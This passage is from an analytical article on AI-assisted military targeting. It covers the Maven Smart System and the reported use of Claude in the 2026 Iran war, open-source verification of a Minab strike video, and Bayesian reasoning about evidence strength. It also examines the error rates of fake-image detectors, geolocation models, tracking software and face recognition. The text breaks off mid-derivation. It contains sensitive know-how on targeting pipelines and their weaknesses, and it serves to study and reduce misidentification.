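# How errors compound when AI fuses open-source evidence into targeting decisions

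## How open-source evidence reaches a targeting decision

Targeting is the process by which an armed force decides what to attack, in what order and with which weapons. Much of the information used in targeting has always been secret, such as radio intercepts, reconnaissance photographs and agents' reports. Commercial satellites, smartphones and social media have added a large supply of open-source evidence, information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as posts, news, satellite images and public maps. Military staffs now combine the two kinds, increasingly with AI. Combining several pieces of evidence into one estimate or judgement is usually called fusion.

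The best-known examples come from Ukraine. In *Digital Targeting*, King (2024) describes how Ukraine and its allies have used open sources, decrypted phone and radio messages, and satellite images to locate Russian forces. King attributes Ukraine's strike on a barracks at Makiivka (King spells it Mariivka) on 31 December 2022 to pictures that Russian soldiers had posted on social media, and writes that American monitoring software "seems to have" found them and recommended the attack. King's caution is warranted because most of that process remains classified. The posts in this case led to a real barracks, but King warns that biased or deliberately poisoned data can lead to false targeting.

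More is public about the Maven Smart System than about any other American system of this kind. The US government owns the software platform, and Palantir builds it. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with the narrower aim of finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. By September 2026 every US combatant command used it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). According to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026), officials credit it with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war against Iran that began in February 2026, and say it takes in about 6 million pages of text a day.

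Most of Maven's inputs are military: drone video, radar, signals intelligence and reports from friendly units. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports 179 separate data sources at one command in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS analysts that the number has since grown considerably. Open sources are among the inputs. Breaking Defense's *New contract expands Maven AI's users 'from hundreds to thousands' worldwide* (2024) lists social media posts alongside satellite intelligence, and Poulson, in *Budgets Confirm Tech Inquiry's Reporting on Scope of Project Maven*, points to a contract record with a $600,000 payment for collecting and analysing social media data. This evidence establishes that open-source material has a route into Maven, but not that a particular post contributed to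 a particular American strike.

### From collection to approval

A piece of evidence goes through roughly seven steps before a strike: collection, detection, association, fusion, nomination, vetting and approval. Military accounts divide the process differently. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest, and assign them to firing units. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, whose outline appears in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, describes the headquarters staff's work, from a commander's request for options to the orders that send aircraft out. Neither lists association or fusion as a separate step, though a good deal can go wrong in both.

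This section follows one imaginary building, a warehouse at the edge of a town. In the first stage, *collection*, a satellite photographs the district, a drone films the road, and software gathers posts that mention the town. People choose where to point the sensors and which feeds to connect, but they cannot look at everything that comes back. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

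Software does the first reading of the images, a step called *detection*. Computer-vision models, which learn from example images to recognise kinds of object, search satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box on the user's screen around anything that resembles a potential target. They can also count vehicles or people. Analysts are still responsible for checking the labels. Defense One reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now receive them within minutes with the detections already marked. A detection may identify an object as a truck, but it doesn't establish whose truck it is.

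*Association* links each item to an object. For example, a post might say that men are unloading crates "at the old warehouse" in a town that has three old warehouses. Coordinates, timestamps, place names and visible landmarks help identify which one the post refers to, and linking it to the wrong one is a misassociation. Public descriptions of Maven rarely separate this step from the next, so an outsider cannot tell how the work is divided between software and analysts.

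*Fusion* turns everything attached to the warehouse into one judgement about what it is. Software can lay all the sources over one map and leave a person to weigh them, or it can weigh them itself and produce a score. Maven certainly does the first. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Stanley telling a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven fuses everything "into a single visualization tool". That alone saves a great deal of labour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it. It is much less clear from what officials and Palantir have published how far Maven also weighs the sources.

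*Nomination* puts the warehouse forward as a target. Before a war, an intelligence directorate builds a target database, the authoritative military record of sites and their function, and planners draw strike lists from it. The same directorate keeps "no strike" lists of places such as schools. Once fighting has begun, the process can be much shorter. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects an object the software has detected, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen.

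In *vetting* the nomination, analysts check whether the warehouse really has the function listed in its file and whether it is on a no-strike list, and a lawyer advises on the consequences of striking it. The commander then decides on *approval*. According to Probasco, Maven's role in these last two steps is to carry the request up the chain of command and the answer back down. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran campaign, said in a March 2026 statement reprinted by CSET, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

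Most people accept that a human gives the order, but they disagree about how much checking happens first. In exercises, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of the best American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. This comparison covers efficiency and doesn't show how often either cell was right, but it does mean that far fewer hours of human attention go into each target. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

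### Conflicting accounts of the language model

Maven was a late adopter of large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to read, summarise and write it. During the opening months of the Iran war, it used Anthropic's Claude. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes tools that analyse documents users upload and assistants that draw on an organisation's own information. The model's role in choosing targets is less clear.

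Some accounts describe Claude as little more than an interface. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a CSET researcher and former Pentagon official, compares it to a chatbot that sits on top of existing software and has no connection to any weapon. Defense One, relying on Joshi, says Claude helps synchronise Maven's other modules but does not itself recommend targets. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* is a longer version of the same analysis, so it is not independent support, and it calls its own description of Maven's structure "somewhat speculative". Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* provides better evidence. It reports that the Marine Corps said in March 2026 that it would use Maven without Claude, which means the rest of Maven probably does not depend on Claude.

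Other accounts give it a larger role. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists after each round of strikes. Three people familiar with the system told the *Washington Post* that it was helping to provide real-time targeting and prioritisation in Iran, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Manson writes that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards.

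Klare and the *Post* describe the output of the whole system, while Kahn describes one component of it, which explains part of their disagreement but not all of it. Sean Batir, formerly the chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can absorb thousands of detections from the image models and find patterns in them over time. A model that does this is performing fusion, wherever it sits in the system. Defense One (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon would not say how it used such models, although its research chief, Emil Michael, had suggested that one use was to synthesise far more intelligence than a human analyst could.

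Even a model that only summarizes reports, and recommends nothing, can affect identification. An officer who reads a summary of forty reports about the warehouse sees only what the summary kept. If it left out the date of one report, or the fact that two others quote the same post, the officer cannot take that into account. The same problem can arise with models other than Claude, which the Pentagon has been removing from its classified networks after a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use.

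### What counts as a false identification

A false identification is a judgement in the targeting process that a civilian person, vehicle or building is a military target. It is different from harm to civilians near a correctly identified target. If a missile hits a real command post and the blast kills a family next door, the identification was right, and the remaining questions are about the choice of weapon, the timing, and whether the military gain could justify the risk. If the missile hits the family's house because analysts mistook it for the command post, a smaller warhead would have spared the neighbours but still killed the family.

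Armed forces have long had software that, according to Forecast International, estimates blast effects and likely civilian harm before a strike. The estimate takes the target's identity as given, so it cannot correct a misidentification. US records reportedly listed a school in Minab, Iran, that a missile hit in February 2026 as part of a military base. With an error like that, the software can estimate little harm to the surrounding area and still miss the civilians inside the target.

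### How far one report should move a judgement

How strongly a report supports an identification depends partly on the report and partly on something that is easy to forget, how rare military objects are among the candidates. The base rate is the share of candidates that really are military before any evidence about the one in question. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two, and it takes its simplest form in odds. Odds set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is not, so a chance of 1 in 20 is odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

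posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express the base rate. The posterior odds are the odds after accounting for the report. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the object is military than if it is civilian.

In an invented example, 1 building in 20 in a district is military, so the prior odds are 1:19. A post that mentions armed men at the address appears for 60 per cent of military buildings and 10 per cent of civilian ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 60 divided by 10, or 6. One such post moves the odds from 1:19 to 6:19, so the probability that the building is military becomes 6 in 25, or 24 per cent.

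Counting buildings is a quick way to check that figure, which many people find too low. In a set of 200 buildings, suppose 10 are military and 190 are civilian. Six of the military buildings and 19 of the civilian ones draw a report, so an analyst who looks only at buildings with a report is looking at 25, of which 19 are civilian. A report raises the probability that a building is military from 5 per cent to 24 per cent. But there are so many civilian buildings that even a 10 per cent error rate among them produces more false reports than correct ones.

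How likely a building is to be military after the same report depends on where it is. On the edge of an army base, where half the buildings are military, the prior odds are 1:1 and one report raises the probability to 86 per cent. In a city where 1 building in 200 is military, one report raises it to about 3 per cent. Detecting more of the military buildings does not help much. If the report appeared for every one of them, the ratio in the original district would rise only to 10 and the probability to 34 per cent. Halving how often the report appears for civilian buildings, from 10 per cent to 5, helps more, raising the ratio to 12 and the probability to 39 per cent. An analyst has to know how often a detection or a post appears where nothing military is present to work out how strong it is as evidence.

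A second report multiplies the odds again by its own full ratio only if the two reports are independent, meaning that among military buildings, and separately among civilian ones, having one report does not change the chance of having the other. Software is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90 per cent of the identifications it makes with 90 per cent confidence are correct. If software gave every building with a report a 60 per cent chance of being military because 60 per cent of military buildings draw a report, it would be badly calibrated, since only 24 per cent of the buildings with a report would be military.

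## What a single image, post or detection can establish

Suppose someone posts a photograph of men unloading crates at the warehouse from the previous section. The photograph could support three claims: that it is authentic, meaning a camera recorded the scene and nobody altered the image; that it shows this warehouse on a particular day; and that the warehouse has a military function. Open-source investigators have good methods for checking authenticity, place and time, but a much weaker basis for judging function, which is the claim a strike depends on.

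### How investigators verify an item

The standard guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2020. It is meant for producing court evidence, so it is designed for investigators with more time than a targeting cell usually has. The work has six phases: searching, deciding whether an item is worth collecting, collecting it, preserving it, verifying it and analysing what it means. During verification, investigators examine the source, the file and the content separately, then check whether the results are consistent.

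Bellingcat, a group of online investigators, and the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a legal organisation, published their *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine* in 2022. Investigators following it look for the earliest copy of an image or video, because that copy identifies the first known poster and the event shown can't have happened after it was posted. The earliest copy they find may not be the original. OHCHR recommends calling it the "first copy found online", since the file may have passed through private messages first.

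Investigators then save the file, the web address, the page's code and an image of the whole page. They also compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Any change to the file would produce a different hash, so a matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since it was collected, but not whether someone tampered with it before then.

Investigators work out where a picture was taken (geolocation) by matching its buildings, signs and terrain with satellite images and maps. They can work out when it was taken (chronolocation) by measuring shadows, which depend on the position of the sun, or by comparing the visible weather with records. The date and coordinates that a camera stores in the file would make this easier, but social media platforms often remove them.

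The uploader's history and affiliations also matter. Someone who claims to be filming in a town should have other posts consistent with being there. But Bellingcat and GLAN treat checking the source as separate from verifying the content, because a biased source can post a genuine video. The last check is corroboration, which means finding outside evidence that agrees with the item.

An item can pass all of these checks without anyone examining what the building it shows is used for. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which investigates conflicts using open sources, calls an item "verified" when its analysts have confirmed the location and date with high confidence. They can only occasionally confirm other details, such as who the perpetrators or victims were.

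### One video from Minab

A short video of the American strikes on Minab, Iran, shows how the verification steps work in practice. Journalists verified it after the attack of 28 February 2026, so it played no part in choosing the target.

*Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR republished by the Boston station GBH, describes seven seconds of footage in which a missile hits a building inside a walled compound. The earliest public copy that reporters identified came from Mehr News, an Iranian state news agency, on 8 March. Mehr belongs to one side of the war and had an obvious motive to publish the video, which is a reason to check it carefully but doesn't make it false.

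Bellingcat first geolocated the video. NPR (2026) traced the camera's position to a housing development under construction across the street from the compound, and matched the sign at the entrance to a clinic. The Associated Press independently confirmed Bellingcat's location, according to Daily Sabah's *Probe points at US for airstrike on Iranian school that killed 165* (2026). This agreement makes a geolocation mistake less likely but adds little evidence that the video is authentic, because both organisations examined the same footage.

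The video gives some evidence of when the missile hit. Smoke is already rising from the part of the compound where the school stood, so the missile hit this building after the school. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* later used the position of the sun to analyse two more videos, one of which shows the same clinic being hit, and found an apparent time gap in the attack.

NPR judged that the video appeared authentic, reasoning in part that AI-generated videos of the war rarely contained accurate details of an obscure place. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it would fail against someone who edited real footage of the place. Satellite images from Planet, which suggested that the clinic had been hit, are better evidence because they came from a commercial operator, whereas Iran's foreign ministry released the two later videos.

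By this point the video's authenticity, location and approximate time were well supported. Trevor Ball of Bellingcat also identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. The building's function was less certain. NPR described it as probably a health clinic inside what was "at one point" a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, while Bellingcat called the site a Revolutionary Guard compound and the building a Revolutionary Guard clinic. A few seconds of video could not show whether the base was still in use or whom the clinic treated. Even if the clinic belonged to the Guard, that would not have made it a lawful target, because the laws of war also protect military medical facilities.

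### Why function is the weakest claim

An image usually contains traces of its authenticity, place and time, which are facts about the moment it was recorded. A building's function depends on who uses it and for what, and that can change without altering anything a camera would see. If an army moves into a warehouse at night and leaves a week later, a photograph taken the month before is still authentic and correctly located, but it doesn't show that the army was there.

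A verified picture may also fit a civilian explanation almost as well as a military one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that photographs of men unloading crates exist for 30 per cent of military warehouses and 20 per cent of civilian ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5. In the earlier district, where 1 building in 20 is military, a perfectly verified photograph raises the probability that a building is military from 5 per cent to about 7. More work on the location cannot improve that figure, because crates are weak evidence of what a warehouse is used for. A post can therefore be right about the place and wrong about its use. The public posts about a quarry at Thaqban, Yemen, in 2025 may be an example, although officials deny using them and nobody has proved that they did.

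It is also hard to tell from a picture whether someone is a civilian or a fighter. Bellingcat and GLAN tell investigators to avoid overusing the word "civilian", which is a legal term as well as a description, because some civilians in Ukraine had taken a direct part in the fighting. They suggest wording such as "a young male wearing jeans and a t-shirt". An analyst who sees the same young man in a drone feed and labels him a fighter is also assigning him a status that the image doesn't show.

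Object-detection software has the same limitation. A detector trained on a category such as "military truck" learns only what trucks with that label looked like in the training images. Armies also use ordinary commercial trucks, and civilians drive old military ones.

### Grading the source and the report

Many intelligence services use the Admiralty or NATO system to pass on such judgements as a two-part grade. A letter gives the source's reliability, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source whose reliability the analyst cannot judge. A number gives the report's credibility, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for a report whose credibility the analyst cannot judge.

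Rating the source's reliability separately from the content's credibility lets an analyst record that an unreliable source has supplied a believable report, or that a reliable source has supplied a doubtful one. An analyst might have given the Minab video a D for its source, Mehr News, and a 2, "probably true", for its content. With only one scale, the analyst would have had to dismiss good footage because of its publisher or overstate the publisher's reliability.

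In practice, analysts have struggled to keep the grades separate. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied reports from a US Army field exercise in 1968 and found that the letter and number usually matched, A with 1, B with 2 and so on. When analysts grade this way, the number adds almost no information, and a doubtful report gains credibility because a trusted source sent it. In 1975 Samet asked army officers to translate the grades into probabilities, and they differed considerably over what the same grade meant. An officer who receives a B2 may therefore read it differently from how the sender meant it.

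Bellingcat and GLAN use phrases such as "suggests" and "strongly indicates" instead of formal grades. This prevents false precision, but readers can also interpret the phrases differently. Neither the grades nor the phrases provide a likelihood ratio. A grade of B2 on a report that armed men visited the warehouse expresses confidence that the visit happened. It doesn't indicate how often armed men visit civilian warehouses to guard or rob them.

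### How well software detects fake images

Software now does some of this verification. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The best performer, Google's general-purpose model Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the genuine photographs.

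Likelihood ratios work here too, with fake and genuine in place of military and civilian. A flag from this model multiplies the odds that an image is fake by about 38 (60 divided by 1.57). A pass multiplies them by 0.41, because the model passes 40 per cent of fakes. If 1 image in 10 is fake, an image that passes still has about a 4 per cent chance of being fake. A flag is therefore strong evidence that an image is fake, but an analyst who treats a pass as proof of authenticity will let through many fakes.

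Other detectors did far worse than in earlier tests. PE-518, which Yu and colleagues trained, had averaged 95 per cent on eight other benchmarks, on a measure that weights fake and genuine images equally. On the circulating images it scored 61 per cent and detected fewer than a quarter of the fakes. *Déjà VAE* (2026) also reports that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors perform on images found online.

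Small edits were especially hard to catch. Yu and colleagues had the unedited originals for 20 of the altered images, and most detectors accepted both versions in 17 of these pairs. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront to make it look as if a fire hazard had been cleared. No detector told the two versions apart. Adding or removing a vehicle could also mislead someone looking for military activity.

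Some of the general-purpose models' success came from text around the image. Of 126 fakes that came from posts or collages, GPT-5.6-sol caught 62 per cent when given the whole post and 34 per cent when given only the picture. A targeting system that extracts pictures from posts before checking them could lose the watermarks and captions that helped the model.

Even a perfect detector of synthetic images would miss a common kind of deception, a genuine picture with a false caption. An investigator working on Ukraine told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that old or misdescribed images and similar simple tricks made up about 90 per cent of the misinformation their team saw. That estimate predates recent improvements in image generators, so the share may have fallen. But an image from 2014 presented as new will still pass every test for AI generation, and only the checks on place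 and time can expose it.

### How well models locate photographs

Current models are good at working out roughly where a photograph was taken. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, by Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, tested models on 100 private photographs that had never been online, so the models could not have memorised them. Gemini 3 Pro named the right country for 93 per cent, came within 50 kilometres for 78 per cent, and gave the exact position for 66 per cent, though "exact" could mean the correct city rather than the correct building.

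Almost all of those photographs came from Europe. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they did better in North America and Western Europe than in regions with less coverage, and that success depended heavily on urban scenes and recognisable landmarks. A photograph of a rural road in Yemen would have none of these advantages. The mistakes can also look well reasoned. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a photograph of a Sicilian harbour in Lebanon under one set of instructions and in Crete under another, citing palm trees, boats and buildings as evidence both times.

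Newer models are not always better at geolocating photographs. In August 2025, Bellingcat tested 24 models on its staff's holiday photographs, and GPT-5 did considerably worse than an older OpenAI model (GIJN, *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*). Most of the models invented a location at some point. These models are now out of date, but the result is a reason to test each new version before relying on it.

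Targeting usually involves the narrower question of whether a picture shows the building someone says it shows. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) asked five models whether street photographs from 30 cities had been taken within 150 metres of a named place. The models accepted 70 per cent of the true claims and 38 per cent of the false ones. Some of the false claims were easy to reject because they named places several kilometres away.

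The models did worst when the false claim named a place only 150 to 300 metres from the camera. Zhang and Wang report these results as sensitivity and bias, and converting them back into rates shows that the models accepted roughly 58 per cent of such claims. The model with the best sensitivity, gemini-3.6-flash, accepted about 79 per cent of them and 94 per cent of the true ones, so its acceptance of a claim is almost no help in telling one street from the next. Its stated confidence did not help either, since it was 0.8 or more for 98 per cent of the false claims it accepted.

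A caption can also influence the answer. In a second experiment, Zhang and Wang told the models that a photograph came from "near" some real place, which was true but imprecise. Where the models could get little information from the image, their answers were typically about as far from the true position as the named place was, and they often repeated the name. If software reads a post's caption before geolocating the picture, it may repeat the caption's location, and an analyst would be wrong to treat that as confirmation.

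The table converts these results into likelihood ratios for a positive answer. Each ratio compares fake with genuine images, or true with false location claims. None of them measures the strength of evidence for military function.

| Test and model | Positive answer when correct | Positive answer when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an image as fake, Gemini-3.8-Flash (Yu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.6% | 38 |
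| Flags an image as fake, PE-518 (Yu and colleagues) | 23% | 1.7% | 13 |
| Confirms a location, five models, all distances (Zhang and Wang) | 70% | 38% | 1.9 |
| Confirms a location, five models, false place 150–300 m away (Zhang and Wang) | 70% | 58% | 1.2 |
| Confirms a location, gemini-3.6-flash, false place 150–300 m away (Zhang and Wang) | 94% | 79% | 1.2 |

### Why a benchmark score does not transfer

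The strength of a detection as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is calculated from the tool's rate of correct detections and its rate of false alarms. A single published accuracy figure doesn't give both rates, and both can change with the place and the season.

In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon figures that put Maven's accuracy at detecting objects in overhead images at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are too old to describe the software of 2026, but they show how far one system's performance could fall when conditions changed. Nobody could have calculated a likelihood ratio from them without a separate false-alarm rate.

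The developers of a hypothetical detector test it in summer on 100 military trucks and 100 civilian ones. It labels 80 of the military trucks and 2 of the civilian trucks as military, so 98 per cent of its military labels are correct and the likelihood ratio is 40 (80 per cent divided by 2 per cent). An army then uses it in a district where 1 truck in 100 is military. If it performs exactly as well as in the test, a truck it labels as military has a 29 per cent chance of being military, because military trucks are much rarer in the district than in the test, where they made up half the total.

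In winter, snow hides some of the features the detector relies on, so it finds only 40 per cent of the military trucks. Local farmers cover their trucks with tarpaulins, and the false-alarm rate rises to 10 per cent. The ratio of these rates falls to 4, and the probability that a labelled truck is military falls to about 4 per cent, but the analyst sees the same label as in summer.

Benchmarks can also measure the wrong skill. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in one large collection of street photographs, 98 per cent of the test images came from photographers who had also supplied images to the reference data, the pictures that the tools learn from or search. A tool could therefore find the place partly by recognising someone's camera and habits. When they ensured that no photographer appeared in both sets, the accuracy of three methods at naming the country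 fell by 27 to 39 percentage points. Removing the same number of images at random changed accuracy by about 1 point at most, so having less data did not cause the drop.

Two general-purpose models that use no such reference collection, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, rose to first and second place in the ranking. A buyer who had relied on the original scores would have chosen the wrong tool for photographs taken by new people. A military detector could fail similarly if its developers trained and tested it on images from the same satellite or the same few bases, because it might have learned features that other images lack.

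To estimate a likelihood ratio for a new district, testers need recent images from that district, or one very like it, with labels they have confirmed by other means. They especially need many civilian objects. A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 civilian trucks could still plausibly have a false-alarm rate as high as 3 per cent. If it detects 80 per cent of military trucks, its likelihood ratio could then be as low as 27.

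## Evidence attached to the wrong person, vehicle or building

The post about crates "at the old warehouse" could be authentic, recent and accurate but refer to another of the town's three old warehouses. Attaching it to the warehouse in the file would then be a misassociation. The same mistake can happen with people and vehicles.

Combining reports with Bayes' rule works only if they all concern the same object. Data association is the problem of deciding which reports belong to which object. The hardest version involves tracking several targets at once, and *State Estimation* (2026) traces it to radar. A radar return does not identify the aircraft that reflected it.

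### How tracking software chooses between candidates

Tracking software keeps a running estimate, or track, of each object's position and speed, along with the estimate's uncertainty. With each new scan, it predicts where the object should be, compares the prediction with the sensor's reports and corrects the track. It is harder to tell which report belongs to the object when several lie near the prediction, as they would when a drone follows one car through traffic.

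Many methods begin with *gating*, in which the software draws a region around the predicted position and ignores every report outside it. The region, or gate, is larger when the track is more uncertain. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1975), in *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association*, used a gate that should contain the true report 99 per cent of the time. A tighter gate lets in fewer false reports but throws out more true ones. In one modern video tracker, a 95 per cent gate doubled the number of times the software mistook one object for another, according to *ARC-SORT* (2026).

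If two candidate reports are inside the gate, the software needs another rule. The simplest is *nearest neighbour*, which treats the report closest to the prediction as the true one. When the software tracks several objects, a global version of the rule chooses the set of pairings with the smallest total distance. If the objects are close together, random measurement error can determine which report goes to which object.

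Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking*, analyse how software assigns sensor reports to the wrong object, using two stationary objects on a line. Suppose the objects are parked cars and the sensor's typical error is 10 metres. Their model implies that the software will swap the two cars' reports 8 per cent of the time if the cars are 20 metres apart, and 36 per cent of the time if they are 5 metres apart. In the 5-metre case, it will also place the cars about 12 metres apart on average, because it always assigns the left-hand report to the left-hand car, even when sensor errors have reversed the order of the reports.

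*Joint probabilistic data association* (JPDA) uses all the reports in the gate instead of choosing one. The software calculates the probability that each report came from the tracked object, and the probability that none did. It then moves the track by a weighted average of all the candidates. Bar-Shalom and Tse developed this method for one object. The joint version considers all the tracks together and rules out any combination that assigns one report to two objects. Without that restriction, separate tracks can end up following the same object, as *PKF* (2024) points out.

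When two objects are close, JPDA tends to merge their tracks. The averaged position may be an empty spot between two vehicles. Kropfreiter and colleagues show that if two tracks ever have identical predictions, the method gives them identical updates from then on. The tracks still give the pair's approximate location, but they no longer show which object is which.

*Multiple-hypothesis tracking* postpones the decision about which report belongs to which object. The software keeps several complete histories, such as one in which car A turned left and car B went straight on and another in which they did the reverse, and scores each against later reports. Because the number of possible histories grows exponentially, the software discards the unlikely ones and makes final assignments only for the oldest scan in a sliding window.

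This method can use later evidence to correct an early mistake, but it still selects the single most probable history. When objects are close together, this tends to place their tracks further apart than the objects really are. When two paths cross, the software too often records the objects as having approached each other and turned away. If a military truck and a civilian truck cross paths at a junction, the label "military" may therefore end up on the civilian truck.

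### Why a wrong match does not average out

Random measurement errors tend to cancel out. If a sensor's typical error is 10 metres, 25 independent measurements locate a building to within about 2 metres. But if all 25 are of the building next door, 40 metres away, the estimated location is wrong by about 40 metres, and the software still gives an uncertainty of about 2 metres.

*Tracking in Clutter With Nearest Neighbor Filters* (Li and Bar-Shalom, 1996) sets out the equations a nearest-neighbour tracker uses to update its stated uncertainty. After each report, the tracker reduces that uncertainty by an amount that depends on its previous uncertainty and the sensor's expected error, but not on the reported position. A false report inside the gate, the area within which the tracker accepts reports, therefore reduces the uncertainty as much as a true one. For a moving vehicle, the uncertainty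 eventually levels off because the vehicle's movement keeps adding to it, while for a building it keeps shrinking.

The mistake also makes later mistakes more likely. A wrong report pulls the track towards the wrong object, so the next prediction is closer to that object and its next report is more likely to be the nearest. Eventually the gate surrounds the wrong object, and the software rejects reports from the right one as clutter. New evidence then seems consistent with the track because the software uses the track to select it. Li and Bar-Shalom acknowledge a related weakness in their analysis. Their assumption that true reports cluster around the prediction becomes less accurate as the track drifts away.

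In Bar-Shalom and Tse's simulations, a nearest-neighbour tracker lost its target in about 40 per cent of runs when the gate contained an average of 2.25 false returns. Their probabilistic method still tracked reliably with an average of two, partly because it increases its stated uncertainty when the candidates disagree. It needed only 1.8 times as much computation when four returns were in the gate.

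These simulations are half a century old and do not show how well a current system performs. They also scattered the false returns at random, which made the task easier for both methods. A civilian van driving alongside a military one produces a steady series of returns, as any real vehicle would.

### Matching names and faces

To identify a person, the software often has to match names, dates of birth, phone numbers or faces. Record linkage is the task of deciding whether entries in different databases refer to the same person. Agreement on a rare surname is stronger evidence than agreement on a common one. Names transliterated from Arabic or Persian can have several spellings, so the software may have to accept near matches, which adds candidates.

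Suppose an intercepted message gives a man's name and year of birth. To use invented numbers, one man in 1,000 has that name, and 1 in 50 of those was born that year. In a city with 2 million men, 40 will match on both. Unless something else distinguishes one of them, the chance that any one of the 40 is the man in the message is 1 in 40, even though his file might look like a perfect match.

A face search compares one photograph with every photograph in a collection, known as a gallery. The expected number of false matches is:

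expected false matches = gallery size × false-match rate

The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. The US standards agency NIST tests more than 350 algorithms at a default false-match rate of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one algorithm, ranked slightly above the middle, missed 1.08 per cent of true matches at that rate on border photographs.

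*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) tested searches using photographs of 12.3 million people. At the default rate of one false match per million comparisons, searching a gallery of that size, with one photograph of each person, would return about 12 false matches on average. If the person is in the gallery, the search will usually return the correct match too, for a total of about 13. Otherwise, all the matches will be false.

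An operator can choose a stricter setting. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) explains that searches need a stricter setting than one-to-one checks to give the same protection. To limit false matches to about one search in 1,000 in a gallery of 12.3 million, the false match rate per comparison would have to be about one in 12 billion. The best algorithms can be very strict and still miss few people. In 2024, one from NEC missed only 0.15 per cent when set to return a false match in one search in 1,000, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

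Even this performance leaves many false matches if hardly anyone the software checks is in the gallery. Suppose an army checks 10,000 passers-by against a gallery of wanted people, and only one passer-by is in the gallery. At NEC's rates, the army should expect about ten false matches and one correct one, so a match has about a 9 per cent chance of being right. Drone footage or a blurred picture from an online post would probably give worse results, because performance depends on image quality. Performance also varies between demographic groups.

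A false match from a large gallery is also hard for a person to spot. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research showing that as a gallery grows, the highest-scoring wrong candidates resemble the person more closely, while the scores of correct matches hardly change. The software has already picked the face out of millions for its resemblance, so an analyst who agrees that the two faces look alike adds little new evidence.

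### The limit that a doubtful link sets

The warehouse example can show how much a doubtful link weakens the evidence. Let *a* be the chance that a report appears for a military building (0.6 earlier) and *f* the chance that it appears for a civilian one (0.1 earlier). An analyst has *n* reports, and one decision attached them all to the warehouse. The reports would be independent if it were certain which building they concerned. Let *m* be the chance, if the warehouse is civilian, that all the reports really concern a military neighbour.

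If the warehouse is military, the chance of getting all *n* reports is a^n. This is true even if they concern the neighbour, since the neighbour is military too. If the warehouse is civilian, the reports could have come about in two ways. With probability 1 − m they concern the warehouse and are all false alarms, which has a chance of f^n. With probability m they are good reports about the neighbour, which has a chance of a^n. Dividing the chance under the military explanation by the chance under the civilian one gives:

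combined likelihood ratio = a^n / [(1 − m)f^n + m·a^n]

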